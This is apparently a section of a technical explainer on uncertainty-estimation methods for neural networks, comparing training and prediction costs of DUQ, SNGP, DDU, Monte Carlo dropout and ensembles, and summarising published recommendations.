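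An evidential output layer needs a fixed list of answers, such as the options in a multiple-choice question. For free text, probly offers methods that generate several responses to the same prompt. Semantic entropy, for example, groups responses with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. In a test with a small language model on one graphics card, generating 20 responses to a question took about 66 seconds one at a time and 10 seconds in a batch.

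### Training and prediction costs

Postels and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 on a single graphics processor. They did not time an ensemble, so the last two rows are calculated from the time for a plain network, assuming that the members run one after another and that a distilled student takes as long to train as one member.

| Method | Training, ms per image | Prediction, ms per image |
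|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| DUQ | 3.68 (3.2×) | 0.35 (1.0×) |
| SNGP | 2.47 (2.2×) | 0.44 (1.2×) |
| DDU | 2.26 (2.0×) | 0.49 (1.4×) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1.13 (1.0×) | 5.17 (14.4×) |
| Ensemble of five | 5.70 (5×) | 1.80 (5×) |
| Ensemble of five distilled into one network | 6.84 (6×) | 0.36 (1×) |

SNGP and DDU took about twice as long to train as a plain network. SNGP and DUE added almost no overhead in tests by van Amersfoort and colleagues, so the amount depends on the implementation. Using an evidential loss should add very little overhead, since it changes only the output function and the loss.

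Hofman and colleagues report similar ratios for ensembles. A single model took about 3 hours to fine-tune on ImageNet, and an ensemble-based method took about 25. On CIFAR-10, the times were 30 minutes and 5 hours.

All the single-pass methods therefore predict faster than an ensemble, but they save less training time than you might expect from training only one network. If spectral normalization doubles the training time, the fair comparison at equal training time is with an ensemble of two networks, which neither group tested.

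Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU where efficiency matters. Their CIFAR-10 results support using DDU, which detected unfamiliar images as well as an ensemble of ten networks. Their ImageNet results suggest caution, because DDU's density did worse than a plain network's output when the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes. For ranking the model's own errors, the ensemble beat every single-pass method in every image-classification test in both studies, though SNGP roughly matched it on road scenes.
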